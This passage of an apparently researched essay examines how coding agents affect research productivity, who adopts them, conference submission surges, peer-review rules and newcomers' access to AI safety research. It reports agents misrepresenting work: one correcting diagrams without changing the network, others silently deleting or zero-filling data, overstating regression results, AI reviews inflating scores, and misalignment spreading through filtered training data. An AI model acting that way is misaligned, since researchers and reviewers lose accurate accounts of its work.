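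Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex. The team judged that this agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did use a real dataset instead of relying on artificial changes. It also budgeted differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final experiments and the paper.

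The study covered only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own solutions. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative claim. The harness bug forced the agents to restart with less context, 14 times in one project and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design.

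These problems probably don't explain the rejections, because the graders objected to basic choices of data and method. The team has published the reviews for others to judge and plans to test newer models. Kong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much wider range of studies. They find that AI is most reliable on structured tasks whose results can be checked independently of the model, and that its ideas often prove weaker once implemented.

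The study did not test the case that matters most to newcomers, in which a person guides the agents during the research. A person with modest training might have helped a great deal by insisting on real data or telling the agent to use the remaining 100 hours. It would have taken more experience to know that the original question was still worth answering.

### Why faster coding does not speed up a whole project equally

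An agent can speed up only the parts of a project that it takes over. If those parts used to take a share p of the total time and now go k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

A coding assistant speeds up only part of a research project, so the remaining work limits the total gain. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose coding takes six weeks of a ten-week project and becomes ten times faster. Coding then takes 0.6 weeks, but reading, planning, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results still take four. The project now takes 4.6 weeks, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take four weeks, so it could be at most 2.5 times faster.

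After that first improvement, the other work matters more. Halving the four weeks it takes would cut the project to 2.6 weeks, while no further improvement in coding could bring it below four. But if the researcher spends an extra week checking the agent's code, the project takes 5.6 weeks and the speed-up falls to 1.8.

The formula compares two ways of finishing the same project, so it does not apply to a non-programmer who could not have finished the project without the agent. That person still has to do the other four weeks of work, and will probably take longer than an expert would.

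Evidence from software generally shows a similar pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete and both supervised and autonomous agents saved 180% more sets of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions.

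Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. At 0, extra code would be useless without more human work, while at high values one could easily replace the other.

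They also looked at four large app marketplaces, where new apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them, and the data don't show which. A similar gap could appear in research if people run many more experiments but few of the results are worth reading.

The study was not a randomised trial, so developers who adopted AI tools may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways, including confirming that both groups had followed similar trends beforehand. They also warn that their figures may not apply outside software.

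METR's randomised trials measured single tasks rather than whole projects. The 19% slowdown in its 2025 trial (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) is now mainly of historical interest.

METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own software, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

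METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

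A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose AI saves no time on half of a developer's tasks and 90% of the time on the rest. If the developer lists only tasks from the first half, the trial will show that AI makes no difference. METR therefore believes the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but it cannot say by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst used deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers to estimate a speed-up of about 20%, but did not present this as a best guess.

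METR is considering other designs, such as shorter and better-paid trials, or giving everyone the same fixed task. A fixed task would suit newcomers better, because many of them could not finish their own projects without AI, so there would be no completion time without AI to compare with.

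## Who is doing AI research now?

If coding agents let people finish projects that used to be beyond them, some of those people should start publishing AI research. A rising number of papers would not prove that they have, because existing researchers may be producing more. The growth may also come from researchers moving into AI from other fields, or from people outside universities and companies who are starting from scratch.

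Most of the available measurements include scientists who use agents in their own fields, such as economics or biology, but do not study AI. These measurements show who has started using agents and is therefore in a position to do AI research with them.

### Which scientists use coding agents

In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) identified users by searching public GitHub projects for a line that Claude Code adds to its commits (saved sets of changes), naming Claude as co-author. He started with about 14 million profiles on ORCID, a register that gives each researcher a permanent identifier, and picked out 15,933 people with a linked, active GitHub account and a recent peer-reviewed publication. By February 2026, 331 of them (2.1%) had made a commit with Claude Code.

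The true share was probably higher, because the search misses private projects, people who remove the co-author line and users of other agents such as Codex. Some commits also can't be matched to a person. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which used the same co-author line to study programmers in general, discarded 1.6 million commits that had no author's account name. These were mostly made by bots or created by the way GitHub merges changes. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 software projects of all kinds for traces of agents. It found them in the files of 12% of projects and in the commits of a further 11.5%, so a search of commits alone would have missed about half the projects that used agents.

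Yang's selection rule matters more here than the undercount. It limited the 15,933 people in the study to those with a recent peer-reviewed publication, so the study could not have found people new to research.

Among the scientists covered, those early in their careers and those past the usual age of tenure used Claude Code more than those who had first published three to ten years earlier. Yang suggests that researchers without a permanent job avoid risks. Economists and other social scientists had the highest rates of use, at up to 3.4%, and mathematicians and environmental scientists had the lowest, at about 1.4%. Leading American universities had the most users. Most institutions had none, but 331 people could not have covered most of the world's research institutions even if use had been spread evenly.

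Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used AI models in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using agents that often was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but 6% in both public health and communication research, and 4% in education research.

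Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs were regular users, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. This seems to conflict with Yang's finding that senior scientists used Claude Code more than those in mid-career. The results may differ because every senior scientist in Yang's sample had an active GitHub account and so probably still programmed, while many professors leave the programming to their students.

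Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use coding agents as those with typically female names. The gap was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI for research, so women's reluctance to try AI at all does not explain it. It remained when Anthropic compared people in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents. All these gaps were smaller for AI use in general.

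Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered paid Claude accounts, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The question covered only command-line tools, which leaves out anyone who used agents through a desktop application. A tool with buttons and menus might well have attracted a different group.

Cost may explain part of the difference between universities. In *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching* (2026), a survey of about 90 academics, 58% used free versions of commercial AI tools and 36% used paid or institutional ones. Free versions are often enough for editing a paragraph, but running an agent for hours usually costs money.

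The survey also gives some evidence that existing researchers are doing more. Over six months, agent users posted about half a working paper more than others in the same discipline and career stage, or around 75% more. They started about 10% more empirical projects, but did not submit more papers to journals. Agents may not have been in use long enough to affect submissions, or they may help less with finishing a paper than with starting one. Anthropic points out that the users may also have been more productive to begin with. It is running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which should separate the tool's effect from the habits of the people who choose it.

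### Researchers from other fields

First-hand accounts give a better idea of what agents make possible, although people whose attempts failed are less likely to write one. Pepinsky (2026), a political scientist, describes the change in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*. In 2022, a researcher with a survey dataset had to know how to load it, clean it and specify a statistical model in a language such as R. With Claude Code, Pepinsky writes, the researcher only needs to have R installed. Pepinsky says he can get a draft article from a dataset and its codebook in ten minutes.

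He expects such a draft to get the statistics right but interpret them wrongly. In several of his tests, Claude Code misread basic regression results as more provocative than they were, as if it were guessing what he wanted to hear. He had already seen at least half a dozen AI-written papers at one academic journal and could identify the problems in their interpretation. He concludes that coding ability has lost most of its value, while subject knowledge is worth more than it was five years ago.

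A political scientist who turned to studying language models would lose much of that advantage. Pepinsky could also program already, though more slowly than the agent.

Neuroscientists also need help with computing. In The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?*, Ben Dichter recalls brilliant researchers who spent months learning to run analyses that an agent could now produce in hours. He and a small team connected agents to two public archives of brain data. Working at about the level of a competent first-year graduate student, the agents reproduced well-known results, such as the response of some motor cortex cells to particular directions of movement.

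Dichter also claims that any researcher who can describe their experiment can now do spike sorting, which separates the electrical signals of individual neurons and used to require expertise in signal processing. He offers no test of this. He runs a consultancy that develops neuroscience software, so he knows the work well but also has a commercial interest in it. He answers yes to the question in his title, provided that a specific person can explain and defend every line of code.

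The biomedical researcher Jesse Meyer came closer to doing machine-learning research. Strachan (2026) reports in *Vibe Coding Comes to Omics* that Meyer built a working tool for analysing protein data with four prompts, in under ten minutes and for less than $2. His group had recently spent about two years on a more complete and carefully validated platform for a different kind of biological data. Meyer tested the new tool on artificial data with known changes, and it found them.

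Meyer then used an agent while designing an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. He checked the design by looking at diagrams of the network, told the agent what looked wrong and received better diagrams. Meyer, who had programmed in R since he was an undergraduate and had used Python for machine learning, eventually realised that the agent was correcting the diagrams without changing the network. A newcomer could easily have stopped when the diagrams looked right.

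Thomas Manandhar-Richardson, whose diary Harvard Physics recommends on its page about AI tools, has used Claude Code and Codex for all his social-science research since October 2025. He warns that agents may delete incomplete rows of data, or fill the gaps with zeros, without reporting it. Someone trained in survey research has reason to check how many people remain in the analysis, but might not think to look for the same error in a language-model experiment where some replies come back empty.

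Psychologists know how to design a fair questionnaire, and philosophers are trained to notice when a question conflates two ideas. Both skills are useful for testing how language models behave. But few published accounts describe either group using coding agents for such experiments, so it is hard to tell whether many have begun. The better-documented cases involve trained researchers who extended work they already knew how to judge.

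### What lists of authors can show

Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before or instead of publishing them in a journal. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) found that the share of arXiv papers with a single author fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then began to rise. It reached 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1% a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of arXiv's main subject areas. In computer science, it was 2.6 percentage points higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

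Authors rarely add colleagues to a paper after posting it, so the recent figures are unlikely to fall much. Of 435,268 papers that had one author in April 2022, only 511 had gained another four years later. Alsudais did not test whether AI caused the change, but Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, found that the timing is consistent with AI being a cause (Contaldi, 2026). The share of single-author papers began to climb in mathematics around September 2025 and in condensed-matter physics that December, shortly before or after much better agents came out. It did not climb in experimental particle physics, where papers report measurements by large collaborations that an agent can't replace.

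A person working alone may be an outsider who could not have written a paper before, or a professor who no longer needs a co-author. Alsudais and Contaldi are of the second kind. Each works at a university, used Claude for the analysis and is the only author of his paper. Contaldi went from his first question to a complete draft in under four hours, with about 60 messages to the agent. He estimates the work would normally have taken him at least a week.

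Machine-learning researchers describe the same change. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos writes that he used to test a new idea by building something rough himself or asking a student to run a quick experiment. He can now get a first answer with Claude Code and a few days of GPU time, without involving anyone else. If he published the result alone, it would add to the count of single-author papers, but a student would have one fewer way into research. In *My week using Claude Code*, the blogger haewonc reports that an agent saved about two hours of writing analysis code for hundreds of training runs. It also made the analysis more rigorous, because nobody could have inspected that many runs by hand.

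The share of single-author papers kept rising after arXiv made it harder for new people to join, which suggests that established authors account for much of the rise. Until January 2026, first-time contributors needed only an email address at a recognised institution. They now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who have already posted in the same section do not need one.

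The rule also makes outsiders harder to count, since those who know nobody in the field may never appear on arXiv. In a self-published *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher complains that arXiv refused to make an exception even after the researcher disclosed a disability. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but it shows the kind of person arXiv's records leave out.

Contaldi's figures for mathematics could be read as evidence of newcomers. The number of different authors who posted a mathematics paper rose from 8,267 in September 2025 to 13,536 in September 2026. He calculates that the additional authors account for 67% of the growth in papers, and that more papers per person and smaller teams account for the rest.

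But more names in one month need not mean more mathematicians. If 100,000 mathematicians each posted one paper a year at random times, about 8,000 of them would appear in any given month. If they each posted two, about 15,400 would appear, even though nobody had joined the field. To tell newcomers from regulars who are posting more often, someone would have to check which of the 13,536 had posted before.

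Contaldi found no comparable jump in AI itself. The number of papers in arXiv's artificial-intelligence category was already growing by about 47% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, and did not rise above that trend once better agents were available. The main machine-learning category was only about 5% above its trend. People were therefore entering AI research in large numbers before agents could do much of the work. With growth that fast, a modest number of extra newcomers would be hard to detect.

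### Newcomers at machine-learning conferences

Conferences have better information about authors' backgrounds, but they publish little of it. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for it. The organisers found this by comparing authors with the final list of people who ran and reviewed for the conference. They write that much of the recent growth of conferences across the field has come from such papers.

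ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions, of which roughly 3,900 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. About 15% of those, or about 590 papers, had only one author, so newcomers working alone wrote at most about 3% of all submissions. Teams wrote the rest of the 3,900, and some of these teams probably consisted of students at well-known universities. The organisers also mention established researchers from other disciplines, whose earlier publications don't count towards qualifying as a reviewer.

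ICLR rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that did have an author on its committee. Since ICLR accepted 27% of all submissions, it must have accepted roughly 450 papers from this group, about one in twelve of all accepted papers. The organisers call many of them excellent. Newcomers can clearly produce good work, but we can't tell whether they now do so more often, because ICLR did not publish the same figures for earlier years.

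Figures on institutions also cover only single periods, so they don't show whether research is spreading to new countries. Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation at NeurIPS 2025, followed by Peking University, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. Leading American universities came first in Yang's study, but he counted only people who used Claude Code, which Anthropic offers only in certain countries. A researcher in Beijing who used a different agent would not have appeared in his data.

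### Wider access or a head start?

Some evidence suggests that agents are helping a wider range of people do research. Doctoral students use them more than professors do, and a biologist can now build a research tool without a software team. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers software in general, estimated the share of Python code that AI had written for 160,097 developers worldwide. The share was highest in the United States, at 29%, but other countries were catching up.

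The same study also supports the opposite view, that the tools first help people who already have money, colleagues and training. AI raised the output of experienced developers and helped them move into new kinds of software, while early-career developers saw no significant benefit. The study appeared in January 2026, so most of its data must come from before agents became reliable. But later data show a similar pattern. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, novices reached verified success about half as often as people who knew more about the task.

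In science, people who were already busy seem to have adopted coding agents first. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) found signs of coding agents in only 58 of 18,247 scientific software projects. These projects tended to be more active than the rest, and among equally active projects, the younger ones adopted agents sooner. No scientific field stood out. Companies also choose who gets to use some agents first. *The Scientist* describes a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, who first used an agent designed for his field through early access from Anthropic.

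On balance, the evidence suggests that agents have so far mainly helped people already in research, especially younger people at well-resourced universities. The evidence that existing researchers are doing more is much stronger than the evidence that people are moving into AI from other fields, which consists mostly of individual accounts. There is almost no evidence either way about people outside institutions.

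Part of the reason is where researchers have looked. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 94% of respondents worked or studied at a university or college and 98% were in the United States. A survey like this can compare students with professors, but it can't detect self-taught people working at home. The gaps may also narrow with time, since well-connected people often adopt new tools first, and chatbot use among social scientists is already more even than agent use.

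Researchers could answer much of the question with existing records. ICLR eventually publishes the names of all its authors, including those whose papers it rejects. Researchers could look up each author's earlier papers, field and employer, then compare the share of first-time and unaffiliated authors before and after late 2025. This would miss people who publish only on blogs, and it would not show who had used an agent. To find out whether agents themselves bring outsiders in, researchers would have to give agents and GPU time to randomly chosen unaffiliated people and count how many finish a study that experts consider sound. Anthropic's experiment gives out access at random, but only to people who are already social scientists.

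## What happens to peer review when papers become cheap to produce?

In peer review, researchers who know a field volunteer to read each paper before a conference or journal accepts it, so extra papers add to their work. An agent that lets someone finish a paper in a week does not shorten the time a reviewer needs to check it.

In March 2026, Raffel predicted that within a year or so conferences would be "totally overloaded" with mediocre papers. He points out that most research projects end with promising but unremarkable results, and that researchers who had spent a year on one would understandably try to publish it anyway. Now that agents can do much of the work, people can produce such papers quickly and in large numbers.

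Prospective students have started sending Raffel drafts that he would bet a language model produced almost entirely, from the idea and code to the experiments and writing, while the student just prompted it along. He does not describe testing this. If he is right, a professor can now learn much less from a draft about what an applicant can do.

Raffel also hopes that researchers will use the time they save to attempt more ambitious projects and that conferences will expect more of each paper, though he does not expect this soon. ICLR's organisers say that competition for jobs pushes even established researchers to use AI to publish more, which is a reason to share his doubt. His other hope is that agents will make reviews more thorough by repeating experiments, checking proofs and searching for earlier work that the authors missed.

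### Submissions before and after reliable agents

ICML, one of the three largest machine-learning conferences alongside NeurIPS and ICLR, has the clearest series of figures. The figures up to 2025 come from a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, which quotes the conference's official email for the 2025 figure. The 2026 figure comes from ICML's fact sheet (ICML, 2026).

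| ICML | Submissions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,513 | |
| 2022 | 5,630 | +2% |
| 2023 | 6,538 | +16% |
| 2024 | 9,473 | +45% |
| 2025 | 12,107 | +28% |
| 2026 | 24,661 | +104% |

Submissions were already growing fast before agents could do much research. If they had grown by another 28% in 2026, ICML would have received about 15,500 papers, or about 17,500 at 45%, the fastest earlier rate in the table. That leaves roughly 7,000 to 9,000 papers that earlier growth does not explain.

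Agents may account for many of these, but authors submitted their papers around the end of January 2026, only two or three months after agents became reliable by Willison's account. Raffel wrote more than a month later, so the jump supports his explanation but doesn't test his forecast. NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027 will be better tests, but neither had a known official total in early October 2026.

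Other causes probably contributed. The 2025 figure leaves out papers that ICML rejected without review, and the 2026 figure may include them. That difference is probably small, since Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* gives 9,653 submissions for 2024, 2% more than the forum thread gives. ICML 2026 also let authors publish without attending in person, which made submitting more practical for anyone who could not travel to Seoul.

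Resubmission could matter more. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 valid papers submitted to its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The other 16,285 could reappear at the next conference and be counted again. This might help explain why ICML's submissions doubled while machine-learning papers on arXiv, according to Contaldi, were only about 5% above their earlier trend.

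The other two conferences offer less data to compare. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to root, a user of a forum about computer-science publishing, and 21,575 in 2025. That is growth of about 18% a year, nearly all of it before agents became reliable. ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026, which its organisers call a significant increase, but those papers also predate November 2025.

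The work of reviewing has grown too. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, or about 4.2 each. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, also have more to do. In leimao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a chair reports handling 16 papers, substantially more than at any earlier conference, and having to work weekends.

Good papers can also strain peer review. The organisers of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which manages reviewing for conferences on language technology, believe they sometimes receive more honest, properly prepared papers than their system can handle. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* calls this a "luxury problem". Better detection of AI-written text would not solve it, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is considering limits on submissions for the first time in its history.

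### How much AI text reviewers see

NeurIPS checked papers for AI-written text with Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and flags each one it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-written text. The table shows how many papers had at least half, or at least 90%, of their passages flagged. Position papers argue for a view, and the evaluations track covers datasets and methods of testing models.

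| NeurIPS track | At least half flagged, 2025 | At least half flagged, 2026 | At least 90% flagged, 2025 | At least 90% flagged, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 28.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Evaluations and datasets | 5.6% | 43.7% | 0.8% | 9.3% |

The organisers cite audits that put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper among the 969 position papers submitted. They also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT was released, and it flagged none. That test alone can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2%.

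The results also depend on the settings. When the organisers used passages of about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But at this stricter setting, three of ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored below 90%.

Detector errors are unlikely to explain a rise this large, but a change in writing doesn't necessarily show a change in research. A paper would score high for AI text if a model wrote up a scientist's sound experiments, and low if someone rewrote an agent's invented results in their own words.

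Reviewers use AI too. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. If these were distributed at random, a paper with four reviews had about a 61% chance of receiving at least one. In a check on reviews from 2022, the detector labeled no fully human review as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector and ran the check, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

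Papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores on average, but reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores. Emi attributes the higher scores to language models' tendency to please people. The comparison does not prove this, because reviewers who use AI might score papers higher for other reasons. If he is right, AI-written reviews would let more weak papers through at a time when the number of weak papers was growing.

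### What the new rules require, and whom they keep out

ArXiv has tightened its rules in three steps. In November 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The endorsement rule for first-time authors followed in January 2026, and Library Learning Space reports that arXiv wanted to reduce fraudulent submissions. The third step is a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments. A moderator must document the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal.

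The endorsement rule depends on whom an author knows, so a newcomer without an affiliation may be unable to post even a sound paper. The ban applies only once somebody finds proof of carelessness, and an established author can post poor papers until then. The ban may also be harder on outsiders in the long run, because once it ends, authors must have each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it, as Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, explains in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. According to The Next Web, the ban will catch only the most careless offenders, since anyone who deletes the chatbot's comments and checks the references can still submit work they do not understand.

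For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits how many papers each person can appear on. Each person may appear on only one paper whose authors have never published at a major machine-learning conference or journal. Everyone else may appear on up to 20. If authors exceed a limit and do not withdraw the extra papers, ICLR rejects papers at random until they meet it.

Newcomers can therefore still submit one paper without knowing anyone in the field. The one-paper limit mainly affects those with several papers, including established scientists from other disciplines. Having an experienced co-author removes this limit, and ICLR's organisers acknowledge that this could tempt qualified researchers to lend their names to work they did not do.

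The limits may not reduce the load by much. At ICLR 2026, about 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer had authors who submitted more than one such paper. By the organisers' figures, that is about 1,560 papers, or 8% of all submissions, and the new rule would still have allowed some of them. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers. But the organisers expect many more submissions from newcomers in 2027, so the rule could have a larger effect then.

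Registration is a smaller obstacle. ICLR's submission site activates accounts immediately for people with an institutional email address, but may take up to two weeks to check the rest. Someone without an institutional address who registers in the final week could miss the deadline.

In its call for papers, ICLR welcomes newcomers who use AI tools, but asks them to keep working if they are not completely certain that everything in their paper is correct. This advice is hard to follow for someone who cannot read the code, because silent errors give them no obvious reason for doubt. ICLR also makes the names on every paper public after review, including those on rejected papers. This gives people who want a research career a reason to be careful, but probably deters fewer of those who only want a line on a CV.

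ICML's 2026 rules target authors who divide one project into many similar papers. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions. If authors commit serious abuse, such as submitting low-quality AI-generated work, ICML can reject every paper that any of them is on. A student could lose a good paper because of a co-author's other submission. With some exceptions, authors must also nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, which is easier for a university group than for someone working alone.

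NeurIPS restricted the use of AI for writing only in position papers. Authors could use AI in their research, but had to write the paper themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. The organisers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without review. For another 123, they requested earlier versions showing that the ideas were the authors' own before AI edited the text. An unaffiliated author can meet this requirement as easily as a professor, provided they kept the drafts. The requirement is harder on people who think in another language and rely on AI to write in English.

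LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety research, bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text, under its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced that established writers must put AI-written text in marked blocks. Software now rejects their posts, as it does those of new users, if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Code is exempt, and writers may report findings they made with AI help if they describe them in their own words. A non-programmer with no contacts can therefore publish an experiment there, but must be able to explain it.

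### Agents as reviewers

ICLR's organisers distinguish two questions for reviewers. The first is whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check. The second is whether the finding matters, which depends on a research community's shared taste. Raffel's proposals concern the first question. Human reviewers rarely have time to check it beyond reading the paper.

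In January 2026, ICML and Google offered authors an AI system that commented on their drafts before submission. It examined about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour each. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that 35.4% of surveyed authors whose papers included theory said the system had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those whose papers included experiments, 31% said its comments had led them to run new ones.

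These figures measure authors' opinions and do not show how many errors the system missed or how often it raised false alarms. Only 869 people answered the survey, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. Google built the system and helped write the report. Still, the trial was open to anyone whose account on the submission site was more than a month old, so newcomers without experienced colleagues could get criticism before reviewers saw their work.

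The system did not repeat anyone's experiments, which is the harder part of Raffel's proposal. To do that, agents would probably need the original code, as they did in Alizadeh and colleagues' study. Codex reached a 78% match from a description alone. At that rate, a sound paper with ten results would show about two mismatches, and a reviewer who treated each one as a mistake would often be wrong. Even an exact match with the code would not reveal a badly designed test.

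Cost is another obstacle to repeating experiments. If each of ICML's 24,661 submissions needed only the $100 to $150 of GPU time estimated earlier for ten fine-tuning runs, repeating them all would cost $2.5 million to $3.7 million, before paying for the agents, and many papers use far more compute. ICLR encourages authors to submit code but does not require reviewers to look at it. Conferences could begin by repeating experiments that cost little to run, or those whose results reviewers already doubt.

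Automated checks already help with narrower questions. ICLR used software to compare the references in 19,525 papers with databases of publications, which nobody could have done by hand. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR then rejected the papers confirmed to contain invented references.

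Conferences also have to decide how far human reviewers may rely on AI. ICML let some reviewers use language models to help them understand a paper, but only if its authors had agreed, and banned other reviewers from using them at all (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). ICML later rejected 497 papers because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). NeurIPS (2026) has announced an AI reviewing experiment and appointed chairs for a reproducibility track, but has not yet reported results from either.

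### The cost of filtering by reputation

A conference can check in seconds, without reading the paper, whether an author has published before. If ICLR had refused every 2026 submission that had no qualified reviewer among its authors, it would have needed roughly 11,700 fewer reviews, or 15% of the total. About 2,900 of those submissions received a full review, with about four reviews each. ICLR would also have turned away about 450 papers that it accepted.

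Restricting newcomers' submissions would save more reviewing time if they sent many more weak papers, and the temptation to exclude them would also grow. ICLR's limit of one paper is a compromise that still gives each newcomer a chance to have their work judged. ArXiv's endorsement rule takes less work to run, but it can stop a good paper before anyone reads it. A newcomer who used an agent because they had no research group may still need someone from a research group to vouch for them.

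## Can more people now contribute to AI safety research?

Coding agents have made many safety experiments cheap and quick to run, so more people can attempt them. But AI safety researchers also depend on experienced people for supervision and references, and newcomers still need someone to help them choose a question and check the work.

### Small experiments on existing models

A lot of safety research consists of small experiments on models that someone else has trained. A researcher might ask a model several hundred questions and grade the answers, or fine-tune it on a few thousand examples and compare its behaviour before and after. Fraser and colleagues needed only two small models to show that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals.

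Small experiments can also reveal effects that few people would expect. In one that Anthropic describes, members of its fellowship programme for safety researchers had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when the teacher and student had the same base model. A developer who trains one model on another's output therefore can't assume that removing harmful text will stop misaligned behaviour from spreading.

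An AI agent could now write most of the code for a study of whether a student model can pick up its teacher's preference from unrelated numbers. The code would have to generate the numbers, train the student on them, and train a control on numbers from an ordinary teacher. But someone still had to suspect that a preference could be passed on this way.

Compute is rarely the obstacle for this kind of work. MATS is a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that MATS budgets $12,000 of compute for each fellow and that most spend far less. A newcomer working alone has no such budget, but could still afford some experiments at the prices given earlier. Formal qualifications also seem to matter less than in much of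 academia. According to Kidd, about 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree, while about 15% already have a PhD.

### Ready-made test environments

A person from another field may have a good idea but not know how to test it fairly. A ready-made test environment could help. This is a project folder in which an experienced researcher has written the code that loads the data, trains the model and scores the result, leaving one part for others to change. Karpathy's autoresearch has this structure, with one file that the agent may edit and another that it may not.

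Sparse autoencoders are a good candidate. These small networks break a language model's internal activity into separate features, which people may be able to interpret. An environment for them could contain a working autoencoder as the baseline, a training script and a fixed set of tests. One test might measure how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the language model's activity, and another how many features it uses at a time.

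Suppose a neuroscientist thinks a rule observed in the brain would help an autoencoder learn clearer features. They describe the rule to an agent, which changes only the code that defines the autoencoder. The environment then trains the old and new versions on the same data with the same compute, so the comparison is fair even if the neuroscientist didn't know to control for these.

A psychologist could use a different environment, made for questionnaires. They would write the questions, and the software would put them to several models, shuffle the answer options, repeat each question and set aside a random sample of replies for a person to read.

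The environment should also protect its scoring code, because an agent trying to fix a crash in that code may accidentally change what the code measures. The environment can block edits to the scoring files or keep the scoring on another machine. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the AI agents got their scores from a remote server.

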